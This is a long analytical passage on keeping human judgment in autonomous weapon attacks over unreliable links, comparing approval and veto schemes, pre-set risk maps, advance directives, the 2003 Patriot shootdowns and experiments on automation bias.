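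A worked example separates the effect of the default rule from the effects of the link and the person. Suppose each message, in either direction, arrives in time with probability 0.8. Suppose also that the person spots a wrong target with probability 0.6 and mistakenly refuses a right one with probability 0.05.

Under approval, an attack goes ahead only if the request reaches the person, the person says yes, and the answer reaches the weapon. Under veto, the same three steps must succeed to stop an attack, with a no in place of the yes.

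| Attacks that proceed | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| On wrong targets | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 26% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 62% |
| On right targets | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 61% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8) = 97% |

The operator and the radio are the same in both columns, but more than twice as many wrong attacks go ahead under the veto. Of the 62 percent that go ahead, 20 points come from notices that never arrived, 32 from errors the operator missed after seeing the notice, and 10 from refusals that were lost in transmission.

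The gap between the columns is 36 percentage points in both rows, and the algebra shows why. Let q be the chance that a message arrives and a the chance that the person agrees to an attack. Under approval, the attack proceeds with probability q²a. Under veto, the probability is

1 − q²(1 − a) = q²a + (1 − q²)

The difference between the two schemes is 1 − q², or 0.36 here, and does not depend on a. In 36 percent of cases the exchange of messages fails and the default rule decides the outcome, however skilled the person is. At q = 0.5, the default decides 75 percent of cases. With a perfect link the difference disappears, and both schemes let through 40 percent of wrong attacks and 95 percent of right ones.

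Shortening the refusal message prevents far fewer wrong attacks than changing the default. Suppose engineers make the refusal so short and robust that it always arrives, while the notice, with its picture, still gets through 80 percent of the time. Under the veto, 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52 percent of wrong attacks then go ahead, instead of 62 percent. Requiring approval, with the original unreliable reply, lowers the figure to 26 percent.

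Requiring approval means missing more targets than allowing a veto does. If ten of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, approval leads to about 55 right attacks and 2.6 wrong ones, while a veto leads to about 87 and 6.2. No person influenced the outcome of any of the 36 attacks that the veto adds, so one in ten of them is wrong, the same rate as among the software's unreviewed proposals. A military should therefore rely on a veto sent over such a link only if it would be willing to let the software attack with no person involved. Many would accept that error rate for shooting down missiles, where a mistake is a shot at an empty patch of sky, but far fewer would accept it for destroying trucks, where a mistake is an attack on a family.

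These figures rest on several assumptions of independence, the first being that the two messages, the notice and the reply, succeed or fail separately. But jamming lasts, so a link that loses the notice will often lose the reply too. If the link carries either both messages or neither, and works 80 percent of the time, wrong attacks proceed in 32 percent of cases under approval and 52 percent under veto. This narrows the gap to 20 points.

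The example also treats the link as equally reliable for right and wrong targets. An enemy who places jammers around decoys makes the link fail where the software is most likely to be wrong, which weakens the veto but hardly matters under approval. Finally, the example assumes that the person always looks and judges equally well under either rule. If the person is attending to something else 30 percent of the time, wrong attacks rise to 73 percent under veto and fall to 18 percent under approval, while right attacks under approval drop to 43 percent. Experiments are needed to find out whether the rule itself changes how well people judge.

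### Experiments with consent and veto

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had 12 participants supervise one, two or four simulated drones on a search for targets. The participants worked under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. One group received computer suggestions that were always correct, the other received suggestions that were correct 95 percent of the time, and nobody knew in advance which group they were in. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over manual control and management by exception. Participants' ratings of their workload, awareness and trust depended on the control mode, the number of drones and the reliability of the suggestions.

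This is modest support for consent. Only one of the two small groups saw any wrong suggestions, and one in 20 of that group's suggestions was wrong, so participants had few chances to catch an error.

There are conflicting accounts of a 2004 follow-up study by Ruff and others. Cummings and Mitchell write that it found no difference. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, cite both it and the earlier study as evidence that consent was superior. Cummings and Mitchell worked on both papers that describe the follow-up, so it is hard to count as evidence for either view.

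Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment, also with 12 people, most of them students or military personnel. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences on a fixed schedule, in two 30-minute sessions. One session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a broken drone, and the other had 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the operator could veto it. In the other three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons, and the software gave different amounts of help with planning the schedule.

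Messages in a chat window occasionally announced that a target had been cancelled. A veto is meant for this situation, in which the operator has information that the drone lacks. Participants still destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The veto group made more of these mistakes than two of the other groups, even though its members had fewer tasks and scored best on understanding the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as complacency and warn against this kind of veto control, called management by exception, where a wrong action is as serious as releasing a weapon.

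The data are too weak to support that interpretation. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the fully manual group also made more of these mistakes than the two groups in the middle. Workload did have a significant effect, so the experiment better supports the conclusion that a veto is least dependable when many things happen at once. The experiment also did not test approval, since nobody using the other versions had to approve an attack that the software had prepared.

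Requiring operators' consent also has problems. In a 2006 experiment by Dunlap and others, described by Cummings and colleagues, operators accepted or rejected attack plans from up to eight simulated combat drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators got used to accepting them. Under higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets.

A veto also leaves the operator able to supervise fewer drones than one might expect. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell modelled the time that drones spend waiting for human attention. Even under management by exception, delays from operators losing track of the situation cut the number of drones one person could handle by 36 percent, for example from 11 to seven. In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), Ruff and Calhoun report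 that participants took longer over a route-planning task when automation was high, because they were verifying the suggestions of an imperfect aid. In a veto scheme, the window may close before the operator has finished checking.

Together, the experiments slightly favour consent over a veto, but they do not establish how much human judgment differs between the two, if at all. The 36-point gap in the worked example comes from lost messages alone, and it would be larger if people also judged worse under a veto.

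### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the rate of friendly fire as 18 percent, which matches two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In a third incident, a Patriot radar wrongly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar.

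The operators saw icons on a screen rather than the aircraft themselves. MIT Technology Review explains that the icons show the computers' conclusions, and that the system sends coded signals to which friendly planes should reply. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery during the war, recalled in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the screens sometimes showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and at other times labelled American aircraft as missiles. A second operator was little protection against these errors because he saw the same screen. A manager at Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that both soldiers have exactly the same display in a battle. Petrov, by contrast, could call a separate radar station.

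On 23 March the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. The plane did not respond to the coded signals. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. Although their connection to the weapon worked, they received little of the information they needed to overrule it.

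Sources disagree on how long the Patriot crews had to act. Cummings and colleagues, who misdate the shootings to 2004, write that Patriot used management by exception and gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss put the time at about a minute and described the crew as deciding whether to engage, which sounds more like approval than a veto. Sharkey cites the case as an example of what a fast veto leads to. If the inquiry is right, the case is weaker evidence against vetoes than he suggests, though it is still evidence that people under pressure accept a label they cannot check.

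The Navy F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April. According to Scharre's account in *Army of None*, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, without meaning it to fire. The soldiers took silence to mean that the system would wait. But it was in automatic mode, in which it would fire unless someone stopped it. Once the launchers were ready, it fired interceptors that hit the jet.

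Psychologists call this a *mode error*, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. Ruff and Calhoun found signs of such errors when participants handled two successive tasks at different levels of automation, and performance was better when the levels matched. A weapon that requires approval while its link is good, but attacks unless vetoed when the link deteriorates, would create a risk of the same error. Its operator might not respond, believing that the weapon will not attack without approval.

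A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. A passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operators had learned to trust the software, which makes sense against a mass missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to result in Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft eventually.

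John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the human side of the shootings for the Army. He criticised both the crews' lack of vigilance and the Army's uncritical trust in the system. People are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. Giving such a crew a veto or approval button changes little. Hawley's conclusion is consistent with an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which described officers who had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and whose skill at keeping track of aircraft had deteriorated.

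People who make the whole decision themselves also fail under time pressure. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how American F-15 pilots in Operation Provide Comfort shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after looking at them from the cockpit. All 26 people aboard died. This case shows that removing the computer's label is not enough, but it does not justify using a veto, which adds the risk of lost messages to the risk of hurried judgment.

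### Stopping a weapon in flight

Several existing weapons accept an abort order after launch. The operator of a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition related to the Harpy, watches video from its camera and can break off the dive, after which the munition climbs and circles again. The small American Switchblade has a similar "wave-off" function. StormBreaker, an American glide bomb, can receive new target positions, a different target or an abort order over its radio link. As with the Tomahawk, a person has usually chosen the target beforehand and the default is to attack, so if an abort order is lost, the attack goes ahead.

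An abort also comes too late if the weapon can no longer miss. Suppose it can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared. In t seconds it moves its point of impact by ½at², so to miss by a distance D it needs at least

t = √(2D/a)

A glide bomb that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared (about twice the acceleration of gravity) needs √(400/20), or about 4.5 seconds, to move its impact point 200 metres away from the target. At 250 metres per second, it must start turning about 1.1 kilometres from the target. If the operator takes two seconds to react and the veto takes one second to arrive, the operator has to notice a child in the street 7.5 seconds before impact. If the link opens for only six seconds in every minute, waiting for it adds 24 seconds on average and up to 54 seconds.

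An aborted glide bomb also has to land somewhere, because it has no engine to fly it back, and in a town there is usually another house 200 metres to one side of the target. Planners can choose an empty field in advance as the place to divert to, but if the field is distant, the abort must come much earlier. Disarming the fuse takes almost no time and prevents the explosion, but a 100-kilogram bomb at 250 metres per second still hits with the energy of a ten-tonne truck at 90 kilometres an hour. A slow drone is easier to divert. One that can pull out of its dive at 10 metres per second squared needs about three seconds to miss by 50 metres, and it can fly on afterwards. However, its link is least reliable during those seconds.

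### Making silence mean something

The simplest improvement is to have the weapon confirm that it has received a refusal. An operator who gets no confirmation can send the refusal again, and if each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of arriving, three attempts raise the chance that at least one arrives to 99 percent. Resending helps against brief interference but not against a jammer that stays on. The confirmation can also get lost. If it too has an 80 percent chance of arriving, an operator who sends one refusal receives confirmation only 64 percent of the time, and otherwise cannot tell whether the weapon has stopped. This is an instance of the two generals' problem, in which computer scientists have proved that no number of confirmations over an unreliable link can make both sides certain. A designer therefore has to decide which side's uncertainty should stop the attack.

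The weapon can also hold fire until the command post confirms that it has received the notice. Silence after that confirmation cannot mean that the notice was lost. In the worked example, the notice and the confirmation both arrive in 64 percent of cases. A refusal then stops a wrong attack with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so 0.64 × 0.52, or 33 percent, of wrong attacks proceed, about half as many as under the plain veto. But only 61 percent of right attacks proceed. Approval lets through the same share of right attacks and only 26 percent of wrong ones, so it protects people better without missing more targets.

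A better design requires a "ready to be stopped" signal. The command post sends a short coded signal every two seconds, and the weapon may begin or continue an attack only while it is receiving that signal. Someone can therefore stop any attack until the final seconds, when the weapon can no longer turn away. With an eight-byte code, the signal takes 32 bits per second, which fits even within the heavily jammed channel's 144 bits per second. If the link delivers either every message or none, and works 80 percent of the time, 32 percent of wrong attacks and 76 percent of right ones proceed. Requiring approval over the same link gives the same percentages, because in both designs the weapon holds fire whenever the link is down.

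A command post that transmits the signal every two seconds is easy to locate, so the military has to put the antenna well away from the people or send the signal through relays. An enemy can stop the attack by jamming the signal, as with any weapon that does not attack when it loses contact. If the link opens for six seconds in every minute, the weapon has to make its final approach within those six seconds.

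The signal also proves only that the radio works, and the operator may have left the room. Railways had the same problem with drivers who fell asleep or collapsed, so they fitted trains with a pedal or button that the driver has to press at intervals to keep the brakes off. Drivers can learn to press it without thinking, and so could a drone operator. A separate press for each notice, to show that someone has opened the picture, would be harder to do by habit. But an operator who has to press a button for every target could press "approve" instead, which would take the same effort and send the same few bytes.

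## Decisions made before the link is lost

Approvals, check-ins and vetoes all need a link that works at some point in the mission. Some military writers would rather have people make the main decisions before contact fails, while they still have time to think. The weapon then carries those decisions as pre-set limits on the type of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the retired American general David Petraeus expects commanders to shift from controlling weapons in battle to programming them in advance. They would also have to plan what the weapons do when communications fail.

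### Carey's map

In an August 2026 essay for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey argues that approval of every attack can no longer be the main safeguard, and he proposes a replacement. His proposal starts with what he calls a program, which sets the types of target a weapon may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do by itself. A commander can take time to choose a program and can record the choice. Commanders of warships with the American Aegis air-defence system already do this when they select settings for different threats instead of approving every interception.

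One program can serve a slow ship for hours. For a drone, the right program may change from one block to the next, and changing it in flight requires the link that may be gone. Carey therefore ties programs to a map:

1. Each weapon gets a certified rating for each program, which reflects how much confidence people have that it can carry the program out.
2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells and gives each a risk class. A cell without civilians or friendly troops counts as low-risk.
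3. Each class has a ceiling on autonomy. In a low-risk cell, a suitably rated weapon may attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly rated weapon may do so, and any other needs direct human control.
4. The commander opens each cell for a limited time.
5. The weapon carries the map and changes programs by itself when it crosses a boundary or a time limit passes.

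The weapon needs only a clock and an estimate of its position to apply the limits, so they still hold when the control link is jammed. As a fail-safe, it switches to its most restrictive mode when a window expires or it crosses a boundary, and stays there until someone loads a new designation. Taken literally, this rule conflicts with step 5, because a drone that crossed a boundary could do nothing in the next cell without a new message. The rule makes more sense if the restrictive mode applies wherever the onboard map has no valid entry.

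Such a map of an area 20 kilometres square takes up less than 10 kilobytes. It has 1,600 cells 500 metres square, and each needs six bytes for its risk class, ceiling and time window.

Militaries already tie the use of force to places and times. Carey mentions no-fire areas, declared minefields and kill boxes, which are areas that commanders open and close for attacks. *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, an opinion piece in The Blaze, uses the orders that govern air-defence units as another model. Under "weapons hold", units fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. The writer would allow autonomous weapons to operate under "free" or "tight" in a war in the Taiwan Strait, but only under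 "hold" in downtown Tehran. "Weapons free" is a poor fit for a drone that hunts ships, because it would let the drone attack any fishing boat that had not been identified as friendly.

Carey mainly wants to make somebody answerable, so every boundary has an author, a time stamp and an expiry. After a wrong attack, investigators can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly, whether the weapon's rating was justified, and whether the designation suited the operation. Answering these questions is easier than working out what an operator was thinking during a five-second approval.

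### One flight over three cells

Carey gives the example of a drone that crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory in a single flight. Suppose its rating allows it to attack armoured vehicles by itself, but only in low-risk cells.

| Time | Ground below | Ceiling for this drone | What it does on finding an armoured vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20–14:22 | Village | A person controls each attack | Sends a snapshot if it has a link, otherwise flies on |
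| 14:22–14:25 | Friendly platoon | A person controls each attack | The same, and the vehicle may be the platoon's own |
| 14:25–15:00 | Empty enemy territory | Attacks by itself | Attacks |
| After 15:00 | The same territory | Most restrictive mode | Holds fire |

If the drone used a single program for the whole flight, the commander would have to choose the one that suits the village. The drone would then attack no targets in the empty territory unless it had a link. With the map, it can attack those targets without a link while following the same strict rules over the houses.

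The limits have to apply to the impact, as the deadline of a late authorization does, because a drone 300 metres inside the empty cell can still detect a vehicle in the village and dive at it.

The drone must also track its position. Without satellite positioning, it can estimate its movement from accelerometers, but small errors build up. A constant error a in the measured acceleration puts the position wrong by ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. After five minutes in an empty cell two kilometres wide, the drone is certain to be inside the cell only if its estimated position is at least 450 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 1.1 kilometres wide, or 30 percent of the cell. In a 500-metre cell, this area shrinks to nothing in less than four minutes.

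Carey accepts that navigation drifts and would refuse to certify a weapon for map cells where its position is too uncertain. Better sensors, or a camera that compares the ground with stored images, would keep the position estimate accurate enough for considerably longer. A cheap drone without either would lose its authorization for much of the map soon after jamming started.

### Directives written in advance

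In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed an *advance control directive*, a document that covers more of the mission than a map does. It would govern an autonomous system when people cannot intervene, either because they have lost contact or because events move too fast or too slowly for human attention. Devitt based the idea on advance care directives, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide.

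A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and decision scientists would work through scenarios before the mission. They would slow down fast engagements in simulation and speed up slow ones, so that people could consider each decision at their own pace. The directive would then record:

- the weapon's abilities and weak points, and the terrain and weather it can handle
- the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance of risk
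- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records that the weapon must keep

In the field, the weapon compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and follows the instructions for the one that fits. It provides its records when contact returns. The commander who prepares and signs the directive needs to know the weapon intimately. More senior leaders need only a summary, but Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the weapon.

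In Devitt's account, a person who signs a directive is responsible for it only if they were free to decide, knew the relevant facts and were capable of the task. A commander would not meet this standard if somebody gave them only partial information to get a particular answer. The standard protects commanders from blame for decisions they never really made, but it also means that nobody may be fully responsible for the deaths that follow from a signed directive.

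Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives, the medical model for this approach, often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations beforehand are rarely detailed enough to cover what happens. A directive for a weapon is also hard to make complete. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether friendly troops are near, can combine in 1,024 ways, and discussing each combination for five minutes would take the team about 85 hours. The team can shorten the work by forbidding attacks in every combination it has not discussed. This is safe, but it may leave few situations in which the weapon can attack.

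Devitt thinks that machines have an advantage over patients here, because designers can restrict them to a few functions and they cannot change their minds. This makes a weapon more predictable, but it is a drawback if the commander would have changed his mind on seeing the scene. The analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient decides about his own body, while a commander decides about people on the ground who have not agreed to anything. Devitt replies that commanders also take a risk, since they may suffer lasting distress and bear legal responsibility. That risk gives commanders a reason to be careful, but the people on the ground still have no say in the decision.

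### Command by intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adopts Devitt's phrase but relies less on detailed instructions. Its model is *mission command*, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander gives subordinates the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and lets them work out the method. A machine would receive this "commander's intent" in a form it can process, and could then divide the task and pass parts of it to other machines.

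They describe meaningful human control as depending on a person who can understand and override the machine. They would instead place accountability with the whole unit, through its training, doctrine and controls on the machine's behaviour. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues more simply that all responsibility for the mission remains with the commander. That rule seems safer, because courts try individuals, not units, and each member of a unit can point to someone else's part in the decision.

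Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover. He orders it to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust and reports that this adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around it adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander is notified partway through the detour and approves it.

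The story presents this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is, because waiting could kill the patient. For a weapon, the same rule would mean attacking outside its limits when the link fails and asking for approval afterwards, when a refusal would be too late to save anyone. Hepworth and colleagues call the vehicle's switch to greater autonomy a fail-safe, while Carey uses the same word for a drop to the most restrictive mode. Anyone who adopts "human command" for weapons therefore has to decide whether a weapon that loses contact switches to greater autonomy or to its most restrictive mode.

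Writers at the Pentagon's Institute for National Strategic Studies use "command" in a stricter sense. They want human command to remain "embedded and actionable at every level", with the ability to intervene, redirect or terminate. A weapon that has lost its link could meet this definition only by stopping.

### Target lock in Ukraine

A target lock lets the operator delay the last human decision until shortly before they expect to lose contact. The operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it. If the link drops, the drone finishes the attack without further instructions.

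The demand for this comes from how Ukraine fights. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and their shared weakness is the need for a continuous link to a human operator. The operators are also targets. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to remove operators from the battlefield, at first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country. This protects them but makes the drones depend on a longer chain of relays or satellites.

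The Hornet, a drone used in Ukraine, can lose its satellite link in a dive. Its satellite antenna has to face the sky, and a steep dive tilts it away, so an operator can foresee this loss, unlike one caused by jamming. He can take a last look at the target and lock on before the drone dives.

Of all the decisions people make before losing contact, this one leaves the least time for the situation to change before the strike. At two arrivals an hour, the illustrative rate used for late authorizations, the chance of someone new turning up is about 0.5 percent during a ten-second dive, compared with 28 percent during a ten-minute delay. The operator has also just watched the target move, which a snapshot would not have shown. But the short delay does not help if he was wrong from the start, and he may have to lock on from far away, when the target is still only a few pixels wide.

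The lock can also shift to another object, for instance if smoke hides the truck and another truck drives past. The drone should break off the attack when it loses the track, as it should when authorization arrives late, because the operator approved an attack on only the first truck.

Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, has claimed fully autonomous kills, but Kyiv has not confirmed the claim (Small Wars Journal, 2026). According to the journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. This ban is hard to reconcile with the automatic terminal guidance that Carey describes at the front, unless it covers only choosing a target and not following one.

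In the Swedish ALMA test of January 2026, the drone chose its own target within limits that people had set, while a pilot stood by as a safeguard on a working link. In Ukraine, a person chooses the target before the link fails. If jamming cut the link to the Swedish drone, only the preset limits would constrain it, so a successful test with a pilot on the link is weak evidence that the drone would be safe without one.

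### What the limits cannot foresee

Limits set in advance reflect what people knew at the time, and that knowledge can go out of date. For example, a commander may correctly class a two-kilometre cell as empty. If one person a day wanders into it, the chance that someone enters during a two-hour window is 8 percent. On a map with 50 such cells, about four will have a visitor during that window, and the chance that all 50 stay empty is under 2 percent. The visitors come to harm only if a weapon attacks near them, but people who flee along a road may travel with the kind of vehicles that are likely to be attacked.

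A cell can also be misclassified from the start. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The American government said that planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases for checking protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address. China never accepted this explanation. If it is true, several layers of review failed together because they relied on the same bad data. That mistake led to a single raid, but on Carey's map every weapon that entered the misclassified cell would act on the mistake until the window closed.

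The precedents Carey cites are less reassuring than he suggests. Pilots attacking inside a kill box do not have to coordinate every strike with headquarters, but they still have to identify their targets. Carey's map would let a weapon attack without a person looking at the target first. A minefield is a closer match, and mines can remain dangerous after the conditions that justified laying them have changed.

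Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work", and it may be too much work. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of the 1,600 small cells needs almost nine hours, by which time the first designations are out of date. Using two-kilometre cells would cut this to 33 minutes, but each would cover 16 times the area and be more likely to contain a farmhouse. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI, as long as people decide on the designations, at a scale that leaves them time to deliberate. But a tired officer could accept 100 machine-drawn cells as readily as an operator accepts 100 machine-picked targets, in which case Carey's complaint about human signatures on machine judgments would apply to his own scheme.

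### A person at the point of attack

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 for keeping people involved in the attack itself. It said that lost communications are the strongest military argument for autonomy, but that unintended attacks are also most dangerous then, because nobody can recall the weapon.

Much of its argument concerns errors that nobody can list beforehand. Software trained on examples can fail without warning when the surroundings change. The Pentagon's Maven program, which analyses images, was trained largely on data from Afghanistan and was not useful for tracking refugees in Ukraine until it was given new satellite images. Researchers have also used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Under Carey's scheme, a weapon's rating can therefore be accurate on one kind of terrain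 and wrong on another. The group would require developers to disclose their training data and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract, which would also improve Carey's ratings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research, some of it on drivers, suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after about seven. Over a low-bandwidth link, the five seconds would have to start after all the information has arrived. The law would also have to require an answer from a person, because otherwise a drone without a link could wait five seconds, receive no answer and attack. Commanders could waive the rule and notify Congress, and they would probably do so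 most often where jamming is heaviest.

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, likewise holds that the preference for a human on the loop is more than normative. He considers the tether a requirement, whereas CSIS treats it as a weakness.

In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz gives the main argument against a rule that a person must be present at the point of attack. A missile that homes in on radars has no human supervision after launch, even if the enemy has put the radar on a school. Militaries have used such missiles for decades, so the rule would prohibit many ordinary weapons along with the new ones.

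The reply refutes an absolute rule, but it does not show that every earlier judgment is enough. The person who fires a radar-seeking missile decides on one attack that will be over within minutes, while a commander who opens a cell for two hours decides on an unknown number of attacks on objects that nobody has found yet. With longer windows and more cells, the earlier judgment has to cover more, and there is no obvious point at which it covers too much. This is a reason to keep windows short and cells few, especially where people live.

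A person at the scene can also attack the wrong target. Ramos (2026), a former Ranger, argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, but acknowledges in the title that soldiers make such mistakes. In October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list, and a fault on board kept them from receiving electronic messages. They could see the building but mistook it for one held by the Taliban. A pre-set limit might have prevented the attack.

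### Using the link for exceptions

Pre-set limits and a sparse link can partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because the limits still apply when the link is down and the link can carry information that nobody had when they set the limits.

Headquarters can close a single cell, for example when refugees enter it, with the same kind of short stop order used in a veto scheme. With a digital signature, the order is about 75 bytes long and takes about four seconds to send even under the heaviest jamming in the Shannon example. An order that opens a cell also needs an expiry time, because a weapon acting on an old order could attack people who entered the cell after it was reported empty.

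The link can also carry requests for attacks that the map does not allow the drone to make by itself, such as one on the armoured vehicle in the village.

Letting drones attack in open cells without a request reduces the operator's load. Ten drones that each propose one target a minute would overwhelm an operator who takes 20 seconds over each. If eight of the ten targets lie in open cells, the drones attack those eight without anyone looking at the targets, and the operator reviews the other two. This takes 40 seconds of each minute, or 67 percent of the operator's time, just under the 70 percent threshold that Cummings and Guerlain proposed.

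The commander can change that proportion by opening fewer cells. With seven of the ten targets in open cells, the operator would already have no time between requests, and the answers would start to arrive late. To have a person see more of the targets, the commander therefore needs more operators or fewer drones.

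## How people judge targets that a machine proposes

If a drone's map lets it attack most targets by itself, its operator might have 20 seconds to judge each of the others. That time protects people on the ground only if the operator can tell when the software is wrong and is willing to overrule it. The comparison of approval and veto used an illustrative figure of 60 percent for the share of wrong targets that a person spots. Experiments have put people in similar positions. Some participants gave up correct answers because a machine gave them worthless advice, while others paid little attention to the machine. Psychologists call the first tendency automation bias. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine.

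### Random advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission of 12 rounds. Each round had five steps:

1. The participant watched eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a mark that meant "enemy" or "civilian ally".
2. One of the pictures came back without its mark and stayed on the screen.
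3. The participant said which mark it had carried, and how confident they were.
4. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again.
5. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take it seriously. The robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not know that its opinions were random and that it disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of the right answer. During the task, they did not learn whether they or the robot had been right.

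| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, it had the same effect whether it stood in the room or appeared on a wall. In the second, people still changed 65 percent of the answers that a plain machine contradicted in a text box. This matters for weapon links because the advice usually arrives as text.

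The fall in accuracy applies only to the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, when it agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy over all rounds of the first experiment fell less, from 72 percent to about 63. The robot's agreement also raised people's confidence by 16 points, although its opinions were random and gave them no new information.

Changing an answer can be reasonable. Suppose a person is right with probability h and a machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the machine is right is

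m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m))

The machine is right in more than half of its disagreements with a person whenever its accuracy, m, is greater than the person's, h. With h at 72 percent, a machine that is 90 percent accurate is right in 78 percent of disagreements, and one that guesses at random is right in 28 percent. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They acted sensibly given that belief, but their mistake was to hold it without evidence. This suggests that operators need to know a system's measured error rate on the kind of target they are judging.

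People also used some of their own judgment. They were less likely to change correct answers than wrong ones, and those who kept their answers had been more confident from the start (in the first experiment, 66 percent against 49 percent for those who changed them). People were also more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse.

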